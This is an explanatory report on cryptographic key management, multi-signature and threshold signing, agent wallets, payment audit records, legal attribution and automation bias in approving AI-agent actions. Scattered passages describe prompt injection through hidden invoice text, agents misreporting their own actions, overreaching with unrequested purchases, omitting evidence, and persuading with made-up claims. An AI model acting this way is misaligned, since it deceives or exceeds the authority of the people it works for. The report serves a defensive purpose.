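NIST's main guide to managing keys is Special Publication 800-57. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) proposes a new version, but Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?* advises companies to keep following the 2020 version until NIST finishes the revision. The guide covers a key's life from before its first use, through active use, to retirement and destruction. If a key is compromised at any point, the organisation has to stop trusting it at once.

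An organisation should generate its keys inside the HSM, in front of witnesses, so that no laptop ever has a copy. NIST is revising its advice on key generation, and *Call for comments* (Silberg, 2026) lists new methods for deriving a key pair from a shorter secret called a seed. Anyone with the seed can recreate the key pair, so the seed needs the same protection as the private key.

To back up a key, the HSM encrypts it and transfers it to a second HSM at another site. The company should test the backup by restoring it and making a signature, because a fault may otherwise go unnoticed until the first machine fails. It should also use each key for just one purpose. If the same key signs payments and software, a leak from the software team's systems puts the bank account at risk.

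Keys also need replacing while they still work, which is called rotation. Huston (2026), in *Rolling the Root Key*, explains that the longer a key is in use, the more time an attacker has to work out the private key. For a modern key, undetected theft is usually the greater danger, and rotation limits how long the stolen copy works. NIST's 2020 guide suggests using a private signing key for one to three years. To rotate a key, the organisation has to publish the new public key, wait for everyone to accept it, switch to the new private key and then withdraw the old public key. If it skips the last step, a thief can keep using the old key, as Storm-0558 did.

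When the company destroys a private key, it has to destroy every copy, including backups, so it needs an inventory of them. It should keep the public key, as it does for an approver who has left.

### How several people guard the internet's root key

The internet's naming system, DNS, translates a name such as bank.example into a computer's numeric address. Its security extension, DNSSEC, lets other computers check signatures on those answers. The signatures form a chain that starts with a single root key. IANA publishes its rules for managing this key, so anyone can study how a small group controls a key that much of the internet relies on.

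IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires at least three of seven "crypto officers" to activate an HSM containing the key. The officers come from separate organisations, and none may work for ICANN, which oversees IANA, or for Verisign, which handles the routine signing. Each officer has a smartcard, and at least three must stay while the HSM is active. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA prints in the policy, so the PIN adds no security. The protection comes from the cards, the safes and the guarded building.

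IANA permits the root key to sign only the list of public keys for the root of DNS, apart from signatures that prove IANA has the key. Verisign submits the working keys, which are used for daily signing while the root key stays offline. Before signing, IANA staff must authenticate the working keys, either through the previous set or by confirming them with Verisign's representatives. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that IANA usually holds four ceremonies a year and at each one signs the working keys for a three-month period.

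A company can copy this arrangement by keeping a master payment key offline and using it every quarter to authorise a new working key in an HSM. Someone who steals the working key can use it only until the quarter ends, as long as the bank checks its expiry date. The ceremony is far too slow to approve twenty payments a day.

To meet less often during the pandemic, the group signed the working keys for three quarters instead of one in April 2020. It didn't meet again until February 2021. This kept DNSSEC running, but somebody had to guard the signatures that weren't yet due for use. IANA's policy now requires secure storage for such signatures and approval from executives at both organisations.

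On 11 October 2026, IANA replaced the root key for only the second time. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* and its calendar of ceremonies give most of these dates:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 26 April 2024 | IANA generates the new key, KSK-2024 |
| 17 July 2024 | It imports the key at its second site |
| 11 January 2025 | It publishes the new public key |
| 10 February 2025 | Computers that check DNSSEC can begin to trust the key automatically |
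| 11 October 2026 | The new key takes over the signing |
| 11 January 2027 | IANA plans to revoke the old key |
| 29 April 2027 | It plans to delete the old private key |

The 30 days between a new key's publication and its acceptance as trusted help protect against false keys. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that the old key must sign the new one, and that an attacker who introduced a false key would have to keep control for more than a month before other computers trusted it. The seven-day wait for a new approver's key also gives the company time to notice a fraud.

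IANA expects to use a root key for about five years, but it used the previous one for eight, partly because of the pandemic. It also had to start again after generating a replacement in April 2023 because, as ICANN explains, new HSMs required a new key. Before buying an HSM, a company should therefore ask the maker how it can move its keys to another model.

Before ICANN switched to the new key, more than 95% of the systems that report their status had adopted it. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned, but it was still assessing reports that some systems had been affected. A company has fewer systems to update, but it should still expect to miss one. Signing a small payment with the new key before the old one expires would show whether the bank accepts the new key.

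### Four ways to require several people

An organisation can require several people to act together in four ways.

| Method | Where the whole key is | What the verifier receives | Good use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dual control | In an HSM that needs more than one person to activate it | One signature | An offline master key |
| Secret sharing | Nowhere, until enough people combine their shares | One signature | Backups |
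| Multiple signatures | There is no common key, because each person has her own | A signature from each person | Approvals |
| Threshold signature | Nowhere, if the holders create the shares jointly | One signature | A payment or wallet key in regular use |

Dual control is the simplest to add, because the verifier doesn't have to change. But once two people have activated the HSM, it can sign many requests, so they have to watch what it signs. The root key's officers can do that during a ceremony that lasts a few hours.

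With multiple signatures, the auditor can see who approved each payment and check every signature separately. The bank or the company's signer has to check that enough different people signed the same statement. It must count people, not keys, because the finance manager has two keys.

The other two methods rely on splitting a key.

### Splitting a secret into three shares

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret so that any chosen number of shares can recover it, while fewer reveal nothing. Suppose the secret is 5 and the company wants any two of three directors to be able to recover it. It picks a random number, here 3, and uses the line

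*f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x* (mod 17).

"Mod 17" means taking the remainder after division by 17, so the numbers run from 0 to 16 and then start again. The three directors receive *f*(1) = 8, *f*(2) = 11 and *f*(3) = 14.

Two points determine a line. If the first and third directors combine their shares, they find that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. Going back one step from the first director's share, 8, gives the secret, 5.

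One share isn't enough, because a line through it can start from any secret. The first director knows only that *f*(1) = 8. If the secret were 10, a slope of 15 would fit, since 10 + 15 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits, so her share doesn't make any secret more likely than another. A real system uses a much larger prime than 17, perhaps one with 77 digits. Requiring more than two shares takes a curve instead of a line.

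IANA uses secret sharing for recovery. It splits a key that protects its backups among seven people outside the organisation. Any five of them can restore the key, so it can still be recovered if two shares are lost, but not if three are. Each person must prove once a year that they still have their share. IANA's policy also requires a plan for the loss of two to four shares, and another for the loss of more than four.

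Secret sharing is weakest when the key is used. To sign a payment, the directors have to put their shares into one machine, which then has the whole key. Malware on that machine could copy the key, and the thief could then sign payments without the directors. The method suits a backup that the company hopes never to use, especially if the shares go directly into a new HSM.

### Signing without putting the key back together

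A threshold signature avoids that moment. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify one such method, also known as RFC 9591. It produces Schnorr signatures, whose main part is

*z* = *r* + *c* × *s*,

where *s* is the private key, *r* is a random number for this signature only, and *c* is a number that depends on the message. The formula only multiplies and adds, so the holders can each calculate a part and add up the results.

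In the example, the first two directors could recover the secret as 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. To sign, they use the same weights, 2 and −1, without revealing their shares. Suppose *c* is 4 for this payment, and the directors choose the random numbers 6 and 3.

- The first director calculates 6 + 4 × 2 × 8 = 70, which is 2 (mod 17).
- The second calculates 3 − 4 × 11 = −41, which is 10 (mod 17).
- The sum is 12.

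Someone with the whole key, 5, would get the same result, because (6 + 3) + 4 × 5 = 29, which is also 12 (mod 17). But neither director has sent the other her share, and no machine has calculated the whole key. Each part includes a fresh random number, so it doesn't reveal the share used to make it.

FROST takes two rounds of messages. The signers first exchange values that commit them to their random numbers, then send their parts of the signature. Each signer uses two random numbers tied to the message, which stops an attacker from combining parts of several signing sessions into a forgery. The example omits this detail. Anyone can check the result like any other Schnorr signature.

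The guarantee that no single machine ever holds the whole key depends on how the shares are generated. RFC 9591 describes a "trusted dealer" that generates the whole key and hands out shares, so one machine does hold it at the start. Other methods let the holders generate the shares together, and a company should prefer these for a valuable key. Many banks and blockchains use ECDSA rather than Schnorr signatures, and ECDSA requires more complicated threshold methods.

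The *FROST Interactive Explainer* points out that a threshold signature can't be distinguished from an ordinary one, so an auditor can't tell from it which directors took part. The company can combine both methods by having each director first sign an approval with her own key. The machines holding the shares then check those approvals before they jointly sign the payment.

### How often a quorum fails

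A quorum can fail because thieves control enough keys to sign, or because the company has lost too many to sign at all. Suppose five directors each have a key, any three can sign, and each key has an independent 5% chance of compromise in a year. Thieves succeed if they compromise three, four or five keys. The chance is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12% a year. The 10 is the number of ways to choose three keys out of five. With a single key, the chance would be 5%, about 43 times higher.

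If each key also has a 5% chance of loss, the company can no longer sign once it has lost three of the five. The sum is the same, so the chance is again 0.12%. Other quorums favour one danger over the other:

| Keys needed | Thieves can sign | The company can't sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
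| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |

The last two rows match IANA's thresholds. It needs only three of seven officers for the regular ceremonies, where an absence could stop the work. It needs five of seven people to restore a backup, which should happen rarely and would be very useful to a thief. (The 5% figures are invented, and thieves would also have to get into IANA's building.)

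The figures are for a year in which nobody replaces a lost or stolen key. A company that replaces a lost key within a week will do much better, but it may not know that a key has been stolen.

The assumption of independence is more dangerous. All five directors may use the same model of security key, the same approval app or the same help desk. At Bybit, three signers relied on one altered web page. If there is a 1% chance each year of a failure that affects every signer at once, the total becomes

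0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1%, nearly ten times as high. A shared cause of loss, such as a fire in the building where all the keys are, has the same effect on the company's ability to sign.

Adding signers barely reduces the total risk. Requiring five of nine keys cuts the independent risk to 0.003%, but the total is still 1.0% because the shared risk hasn't changed. If the company instead keeps three of five and halves the shared risk to 0.5%, the total falls to about 0.6%. Giving some directors a different approval app and a different make of security key would therefore reduce the risk more than recruiting four more directors.

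### Who should keep the keys

A company can keep its own keys, pay a provider to keep them, or share control. In the table, shared control means that the company, a provider and an independent recovery firm each hold one share of the key, and signing requires any two shares.

| | The company | A provider | Shared, two of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can sign | The company's authorised staff | The provider, normally on the company's instructions | Any two of the three |
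| Who can freeze payments | The company | The company or the provider | Any two, by refusing to sign |
| Who can recover a lost key | The company, from its backups | The provider | The remaining two can sign and move the money |
| Main danger | Dishonest staff or a failed backup | Someone takes over the company's account, or the provider fails | Two holders collude or share the same flaw |

A bank or another intermediary may also be able to stop a payment, whoever has the key. Some issuers of digital money can do this too. For example, Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, can freeze USDC at a particular address.

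Keeping keys in-house makes most sense for a company that already has trained staff and two secure sites. A small company is more likely to lose a backup than to suffer a break-in at a good provider. But it should find out what the provider requires before signing with the company's key. If a password and a phone call are enough to get a signature, the provider's HSM won't protect the money.

In the shared arrangement, the provider can't spend the money alone, and the company can still move it if the provider closes. But the company can bypass the provider's checks by going to the recovery firm. That firm should therefore require its own proof of approval and wait a few days before it signs.

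### Wallets made for agents in 2026

Several companies now offer wallets that let agents spend digital money without receiving the key. This improves on common practice. Erik Reppel, an engineering head at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, told HODL FM that most agents with wallets just store a private key on disk, where malware or the agent itself could copy it.

Coinbase launched its Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026. According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain services company, the wallets keep the key in a TEE and give the agent only a reference to the wallet, its balance and a list of permitted operations. Software outside the language model checks spending limits and permitted addresses, so a prompt injection can't change them. Coinbase also screens transactions and can block suspicious ones.

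Eco, another wallet company, describes a design that combines a TEE with multi-party computation, in which several machines each use a share of the key. A buyer should ask Coinbase how the two fit together. If one TEE ever has the whole key, an attacker can take it by breaking into that TEE alone, rather than having to break into several machines that only ever have shares.

Recovery can also undo spending limits. A report on Binance says that owners can export their keys from Coinbase's wallet, although agents can't. Exporting protects an owner who wants to leave Coinbase, but the exported key can sign without Coinbase's spending limits. The report also says that users sign in with a key for the session and a one-time code sent by email. An agent that manages its owner's inbox may be able to read that code. A company that owns such a wallet should use an email address that no agent can open,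 and should restrict who can export the key.

Circle's agent wallets split the key into shares, none of which the agent receives, and let users set spending limits in USDC. Turnkey enforces its rules at the signer and can restrict the recipient, the amount and the function that a transaction calls. Agents authenticate to Turnkey with an API key, so a thief who copies it may be able to request any transaction the rules allow.

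Another company, Alchemy, gives the agent a secondary key with an expiry date, a list of permitted programs and a spending cap. The owner's main key stays separate, so she can replace the agent's key without moving the money.

Most of these accounts come from the providers, their competitors or short news reports, so they are better evidence of the intended design than of its security. A buyer can test the limits by asking the agent to exceed each one, sending the same requests directly to the provider, and then trying to change a limit with the agent's credentials.

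All these limits work like a mandate, so for larger sums the company needs a wallet whose signer also checks the finance manager's signature. It can also keep only a week's spending in the agent's wallet and put the rest under the control of a quorum. Circle similarly advises users of automated trading to start with small amounts and commit only what they can afford to spend.

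## Records, revocation and legal attribution

When the auditor asks in December about the £5,000 payment made in June, nobody can rerun the approval. The access token expired minutes after the payment, the agent has had thousands of new credentials since, and the finance manager doesn't remember it. The answer depends on the records the company and the bank saved at the time.

### The record for one payment

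For a payment on Tuesday 9 June, the company should be able to produce the following.

| Part of the record | Content | Who signs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | £5,000.00 to Example Ltd, account 12345678, invoice 2083, payment number 90417, received at 15:11 | The bank's payment service |
| Agent | The invoice agent's name, its token's serial number and its proof that it has the key | The identity server signs the token, and the agent's key signs the proof |
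| Mandate | The full June mandate | The finance manager, on 1 June |
| Text shown | Every line of the approval screen, and the version of the approval app | The authorisation server, which wrote the text |
| Approval | Her signature, the data needed to check it, and her enrolment record | Her security key makes the signature, and the enrolling staff sign the enrolment record |
| Policy | The version of the rules in force, the rule that applied (one approver above £250) and the decision | The authorisation server |
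| Result | Paid once at 15:12, with the bank's reference | The bank |
| Time | A hash of all the rows above | An outside timestamp service |

The finance manager's signature can cover the text as well as the payment. To the random value *r* and the bank's transaction challenge *T*, the authorisation server adds the text, *D*, and uses

*c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ SHA-256(*T*) ‖ SHA-256(*D*))

as the WebAuthn challenge. If the company later produces a different text, the hash won't match. This proves which text the server had fixed before she signed, although a compromised phone could have displayed another.

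The July version of the AIMS draft on agent identity, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), requires less: tamper-evident records of the agent's identifier, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the action and the decision on it, the time with a transaction number, the risk assessment behind the decision, and any revocation with its cause. It does not require a record of the text shown or the approver's signature, so the finance manager could still deny that she approved anything even if the log met every requirement.

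The draft lets each company decide how long to keep its records. In England, someone can usually bring a contract claim up to six years after the breach, so six years is a sensible minimum there. The draft also advises services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the whole token.

In the table, the agent signs only the proof that it has its key. If text hidden in an invoice has taken over the agent, the agent can write a false log as easily as it can request a false payment. Even without an attacker, a language model may describe its own actions inaccurately. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) therefore have each party record its own part, with a shared trace number to link the records. The bank records the request it received, whatever the agent reported. They say an agent's own log is useful for monitoring but can't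 give a third party non-repudiation. A mismatch between records, such as £500 in the agent's log and £5,000 in the bank's, is still a reason to investigate.

Separate records also help when several agents share a task. In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. If each party has recorded what it received and passed on, she can find where the request changed and whom to ask for a refund. The design doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude. It is also an early draft with placeholder field names.

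### Detecting a changed entry

A hash chain makes it harder to rewrite a log unnoticed, because each entry's hash also covers the previous one. A real chain applies SHA-256 to complete entries, but a toy version with small numbers works the same way. The toy version starts from 0 and, for each payment, multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the amount and takes the remainder after division by 97.

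| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Hash if entry 2 becomes £500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £240 | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | £5,000 | 28 | 87 |
| 3 | £180 | 72 | 80 |

For the second entry, 10 × 46 + 5,000 = 5,460, which leaves a remainder of 28. If an administrator changes the amount to £500 and does nothing else, anyone who recalculates the hash gets 87 and notices the mismatch. (In the toy version, £5,097 would also give 28. With SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find such a substitute.)

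A more careful administrator recalculates the later hashes too. The log is then consistent again, with a final hash of 80. The auditor can detect the change only with a copy of the old final hash, 72, kept somewhere the administrator couldn't reach.

A trusted timestamp provides such a copy. The company sends only the final hash, not the payments, to an outside service, which adds the time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result. If the service signed 72 at 18:00 on Tuesday, the three original entries existed by then. The administrator can still rewrite anything added since the last timestamp, so the company should get one immediately for each top-tier action and perhaps once an hour for the rest.

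Timestamps don't stop the company from keeping two chains, one with £5,000 and one with £500, getting both timestamped and showing the auditor whichever suits it. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out SCITT, an internet standard for transparency services, which address this problem. A transparency service checks who signed a statement, adds it to a log that only grows, and returns a signed receipt. Everyone with access to the log must see the same statements in the same order, so an auditor who looked up payment 90417 would find both versions. The standard was written with software supply chains in mind, and Kühlewind and Birkholz propose using it for agents' records.

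Receipts stay short even when the log is long. In the standard's example, the service hashes a log's eight entries in pairs, then hashes the four results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. To connect the eighth entry to that last hash, the receipt needs only three other hashes: one for the seventh entry, one for the fifth and sixth together, and one for the first four. With a million entries, a receipt would need about 20.

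To keep the payment details private, the company can register a hash of them instead. It should add a random value to the details before hashing and keep that value with the record. Without the random value, a computer could find an eight-digit account number by hashing all 100 million possibilities in seconds.

These methods detect changes but don't prevent them. Once the administrator has overwritten £5,000 with £500, the hash shows that something changed but can't restore the original. To preserve the original, the company needs a second copy under someone else's control, or storage that blocks overwriting until an entry's retention period ends.

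A payment that nobody logged leaves no mismatch in the log. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a signer can register only some of its statements, and that a registered statement can be false. They advise recipients to reject statements without a receipt from a service they trust. A bank could apply this to the largest payments by releasing the money only if the approval comes with a receipt. For smaller payments, the company can compare its log with the bank's list each day. If the bank lists 412 payments and the log has 411, at least one payment was not logged.

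### Lost keys, departed approvers and hijacked agents

When something goes wrong with a credential, the company should take these steps:

1. Block the credential. One person should be able to do this at once, but lifting the block should take several.
2. Stop the tokens and approvals already issued.
3. Establish the last time the company could trust the credential, and find every action since.
4. Reverse what it can, starting with payments.

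The details depend on the incident.

| | Lost security key | Approver who has left | Hijacked agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What to block | That key, but not her spare | Her authority, then her keys | Its key, its mandate and its sub-agents' mandates |
| What to stop | Unused approvals signed with the key | Her unused approvals, and mandates that no other approver takes over | Its access tokens and any approvals it holds |
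| Last trusted time | When she last certainly had the key | When her authority ended | Before it read the harmful text |
| What to look for | Everything the key signed, and any new device registered with it | Approvals dated later | Payments, messages sent, and everything it could read |

A company can easily overlook the second step. The bank can check some access tokens by itself, using their signature and expiry time. If the authorisation server issued such a token at 15:00 for one hour, and the company blocks the agent at 15:05, the token may work for another 55 minutes. For other tokens, the bank checks with the authorisation server that the token is still active each time it is used, so a block takes effect at the next request. This requires an extra message and stops all payments if the server fails, but it is worthwhile for payments above the agent's own limit.

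Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. These credentials end a hijacked agent's access only after someone tells the identity server to stop renewing them. Until then, the agent may get a new token every hour, because a prompt injection doesn't change the software or machine that the server checks.

The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, lets one service send signed warnings to others. For example, the company's server could notify the bank when it ends a session or disables an account. Under the AIMS draft, a service that receives such a warning must stop using the affected tokens, but subscribing to the warnings is optional. The company should therefore ask whether its bank subscribes, then block a test agent and measure how long the bank keeps accepting the agent's requests.

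Suppose the finance manager reports on Friday at 09:00 that a security key is missing, and the company blocks it at 09:10. She last used it at her desk on Wednesday at 17:30, so that is the last trusted time. Everything the key signed between then and the block is suspect, including approvals made before she noticed the loss.

Timestamps from an outside service show which signatures were made before the key was lost, so the company can keep relying on them. A WebAuthn signature doesn't record when it was made, so a thief with the key and its PIN could sign a mandate on Thursday and date it Monday. If the service timestamped a mandate on Monday, before the loss, the mandate is unaffected. If the first timestamp is from Thursday, the company should treat the mandate as forged until the finance manager confirms it. Without timestamps, the company would have to doubt every mandate the key had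 ever signed.

After a certificate expires, a program may reject an old signature that was valid when it was made. A timestamp from before the expiry date lets an auditor check the certificate as it stood then. The timestamp service's key also expires eventually, so a company should get new timestamps for its old records before that happens.

### Whose act it was in law

An auditor wants the name of the person who approved a payment. A court may first ask whether the payment counts as the company's act, and then who bears the loss.

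In the United States, the main state law on electronic signatures is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Under section 9, an electronic signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. A party may prove this in any manner, including by showing how effective a security procedure was. The finance manager's signature, her key's attestation and her enrolment record are all evidence of this kind. The section doesn't presume that a valid signature is hers, so she can still argue that someone else used the key.

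Section 14 covers "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person reviewing each step. They can form a contract even if nobody knew of their actions or the resulting terms. An agent that buys ten monitors can therefore bind the company without anyone signing the order.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most business bank transfers in the United States. If the company and its bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the company may bear the loss from an unauthorised payment. The company can avoid that loss by proving that the thief didn't gain access through the company's own staff or systems. A company that agrees to let its payment key authorise every transfer therefore accepts much of the risk of that key being stolen.

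The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), from the UN's trade law commission, covers agents more directly, but it has legal force only where a state enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed or, if there is none, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Courts can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A surprising result isn't enough to avoid attribution. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

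UNCITRAL distinguishes attribution from liability and from authentication, which concerns who really sent a message. Under article 7, the £5,000 payment would probably be attributed to the company whether or not the finance manager approved it. The company still needs her signature to show who approved it.

Under the rule on agreed procedures, a company could write into its supplier contracts that an agent's order above £250 counts as the company's own only if an approver has signed it. The May 2026 working draft of *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains proposed standard terms for contracts between businesses, but the European Law Institute had not adopted it.

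Article 8, which is optional for states, prevents the other party from relying on an agent's action if the agent's user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A supplier who hid instructions in an invoice to get extra orders couldn't rely on those orders, but an honest supplier who received an odd but plausible order probably could.

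When a company acts only through software, courts have to decide what the company expected. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over automated trades at about 250 times the market price, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That software followed fixed rules, but nobody writes a language model's individual decisions, so the programmer's knowledge is a poorer guide. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on state of mind but left the matter to judges. A signed mandate may be the best evidence of what a company expected its AI agent to do.

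### Sole control when software can trigger the key

Article 26 of the EU's eIDAS regulation (Regulation 910/2014) sets four conditions for an advanced electronic signature. The signature must be uniquely linked to the signatory, be capable of identifying her, and reveal any later change to the signed data. It must also be made with a key that she can, "with a high level of confidence", use under her sole control. The UK kept these conditions after leaving the EU.

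A signatory has to be a natural person, so an agent can't make an advanced signature in its own name. If the agent can sign with a finance manager's key without her, for example because she left it unlocked in a computer that doesn't require a touch to sign, it is hard to see how she has sole control of the key. The signature may then be mathematically valid but still fail the sole-control condition for an advanced signature.

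Whether the signatory has sole control is less clear when software can request a signature but she has to touch the key and enter a PIN. She arguably does, because the regulation's test is who can use the key, and nobody can use it without her touch and PIN. The argument against is that malware can determine what reaches the key. The case for sole control is much weaker if she types her PIN on a computer the agent controls, or if one touch unlocks the key for an hour.

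The regulation's rules on remote signing support this reading. They allow a provider to keep a person's key in its own HSM, so sole control doesn't require her to physically hold the key. At the higher of the two assurance levels in EN 419 241-1, the European standard for such services, she has to authorise the use of her key for the particular data she is signing, and a tamper-protected module checks this before the key is used. Approving a hash of the £5,000 payment follows the same principle, unlike logging in once and letting an agent request signatures all afternoon.

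A signature that loses advanced status can still serve as evidence, since under article 25 a court can't reject it solely because it is electronic or falls short of the highest grade, the qualified signature. Only a qualified signature automatically has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, and it requires a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider. An ordinary security key registered with a bank normally has neither, so the company would have to persuade the court with the rest of the record.

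When an agent makes a payment alone under a mandate, the company can use an electronic seal, an organisation's equivalent of a signature. The regulation requires the key for an advanced seal to be under the organisation's control, but not its "sole" control, so software can apply the seal automatically. The seal shows that the payment came from the company, and the auditor can check the mandate to see who authorised it.

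## What a valid approval does not prove when a machine proposes the action

Suppose every safeguard worked: the finance manager enrolled in person, her phone displayed the right payee and amount, her security key signed that exact payment, and the bank paid it once. The auditor can then prove a lot, but companies that sell approval systems often claim that a valid approval proves more.

### What the makers claim and what the key signs

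Yubico's 2026 leaflet *AI is Hunting your Users* promises non-repudiation, which it defines as "clear proof that a specific, verified human authorized the action". Yubico says a tap on its key ensures that the approver is physically present, that the approval is tied to a verified identity, and that nobody can replay the approval or manipulate it remotely. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 Ships Hardware-Backed Authorization for AI Agent Workflows* goes further, saying a touch proves that "a human consciously authorized that specific action, right now".

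Part of this is justified. If the signed data includes a hash of the payment and the flags recording a touch and a PIN check, the auditor can show that someone with the finance manager's key and PIN approved a payment of £5,000 to account 12345678. Her enrolment record and a rule against sharing PINs make it very likely that it was her.

But nothing in the signed data records a conscious decision. A signature from Yubico's new previewSign extension doesn't even include the touch flag. The claim about remote manipulation is true only of the data, because any change invalidates the signature. Attackers can still manipulate the approver, as the Bybit hackers did to three signers through a web page. Yubico warns in the leaflet that "security strategies relying on human judgment are destined to fail". The warning is about AI-written phishing, but approving an agent's request also relies on human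 judgement.

For the £5,000 payment, the auditor can't draw any of these conclusions from the signature alone:

| Conclusion | How it could be false | Evidence that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She understood the payment | She pressed the button without reading the screen | Her own answer to a question about the payment |
| Her information was true | The goods on the invoice never arrived | A delivery record from the warehouse |
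| She was free to refuse | Her boss had told her to clear the queue by five o'clock | Earlier refusals, and what happened to her afterwards |
| She foresaw the result | The payment left too little money for Friday's wages | A cash forecast shown with the request |

These gaps also exist when a clerk asks for the payment. An agent widens them because it can prepare far more requests than a clerk, write a convincing case for each one, and find ways to act that nobody expected.

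### When the agent chooses the evidence

Suppose the finance manager wants new monitors, and the agent collects three quotes. It attaches two to its request and recommends the cheaper one. The payee and amount on her screen are correct, and so is the statement that this quote is the lower of the two. She approves it, but the third quote was £900 cheaper than the one she approved. The agent may have left it out because of a hidden instruction, or because it misread the delivery date.

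People tend to accept what an automated system proposes and discount signs that it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. Refusing a proposed action usually takes more effort than approving it, because someone then has to explain the refusal and find another way to do the work.

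In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these overreaching actions (96 of 238). The prompts described each action accurately and made no recommendation, so false information can't explain the result.

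Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, since someone who hadn't asked for $12 travel insurance might still have been glad to be offered it. The study also used imaginary money, and it had one author and no formal ethics review. Still, the participants reported a high degree of control, so feeling in control is poor evidence that an approver actually has control.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six tasks with a coding agent, and in two of them the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants still missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

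Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a single success may be enough to relax people again. An approver who has just caught a bad request may check the next one carefully but become less careful soon afterwards.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The answers are self-reported, though people seldom exaggerate their own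 carelessness, and the sample isn't representative.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answers. Training may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point had a predicted 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice on an easy task, compared with 18.2% for the general public. A finance manager who checks invoices for a living will probably do better than Yan's participants. But most of this research concerns systems that offer a single recommendation, whereas an agent may also have chosen the documents she would use to check its recommendation.

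### When the agent argues its case

An agent that can chat with the finance manager can also answer her doubts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI systems have become, using almost 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities, published the study in June and added a follow-up in September.

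In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. The debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn cash bonuses. AI moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by 21.

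Speed and volume seem to explain most of the difference. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Persuasion also depended more on the number of factual claims than on their accuracy, and people mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

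After five to ten months, the AI's influence on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring for elections but not for payments, because an approver only has to stay persuaded until they approve the payment.

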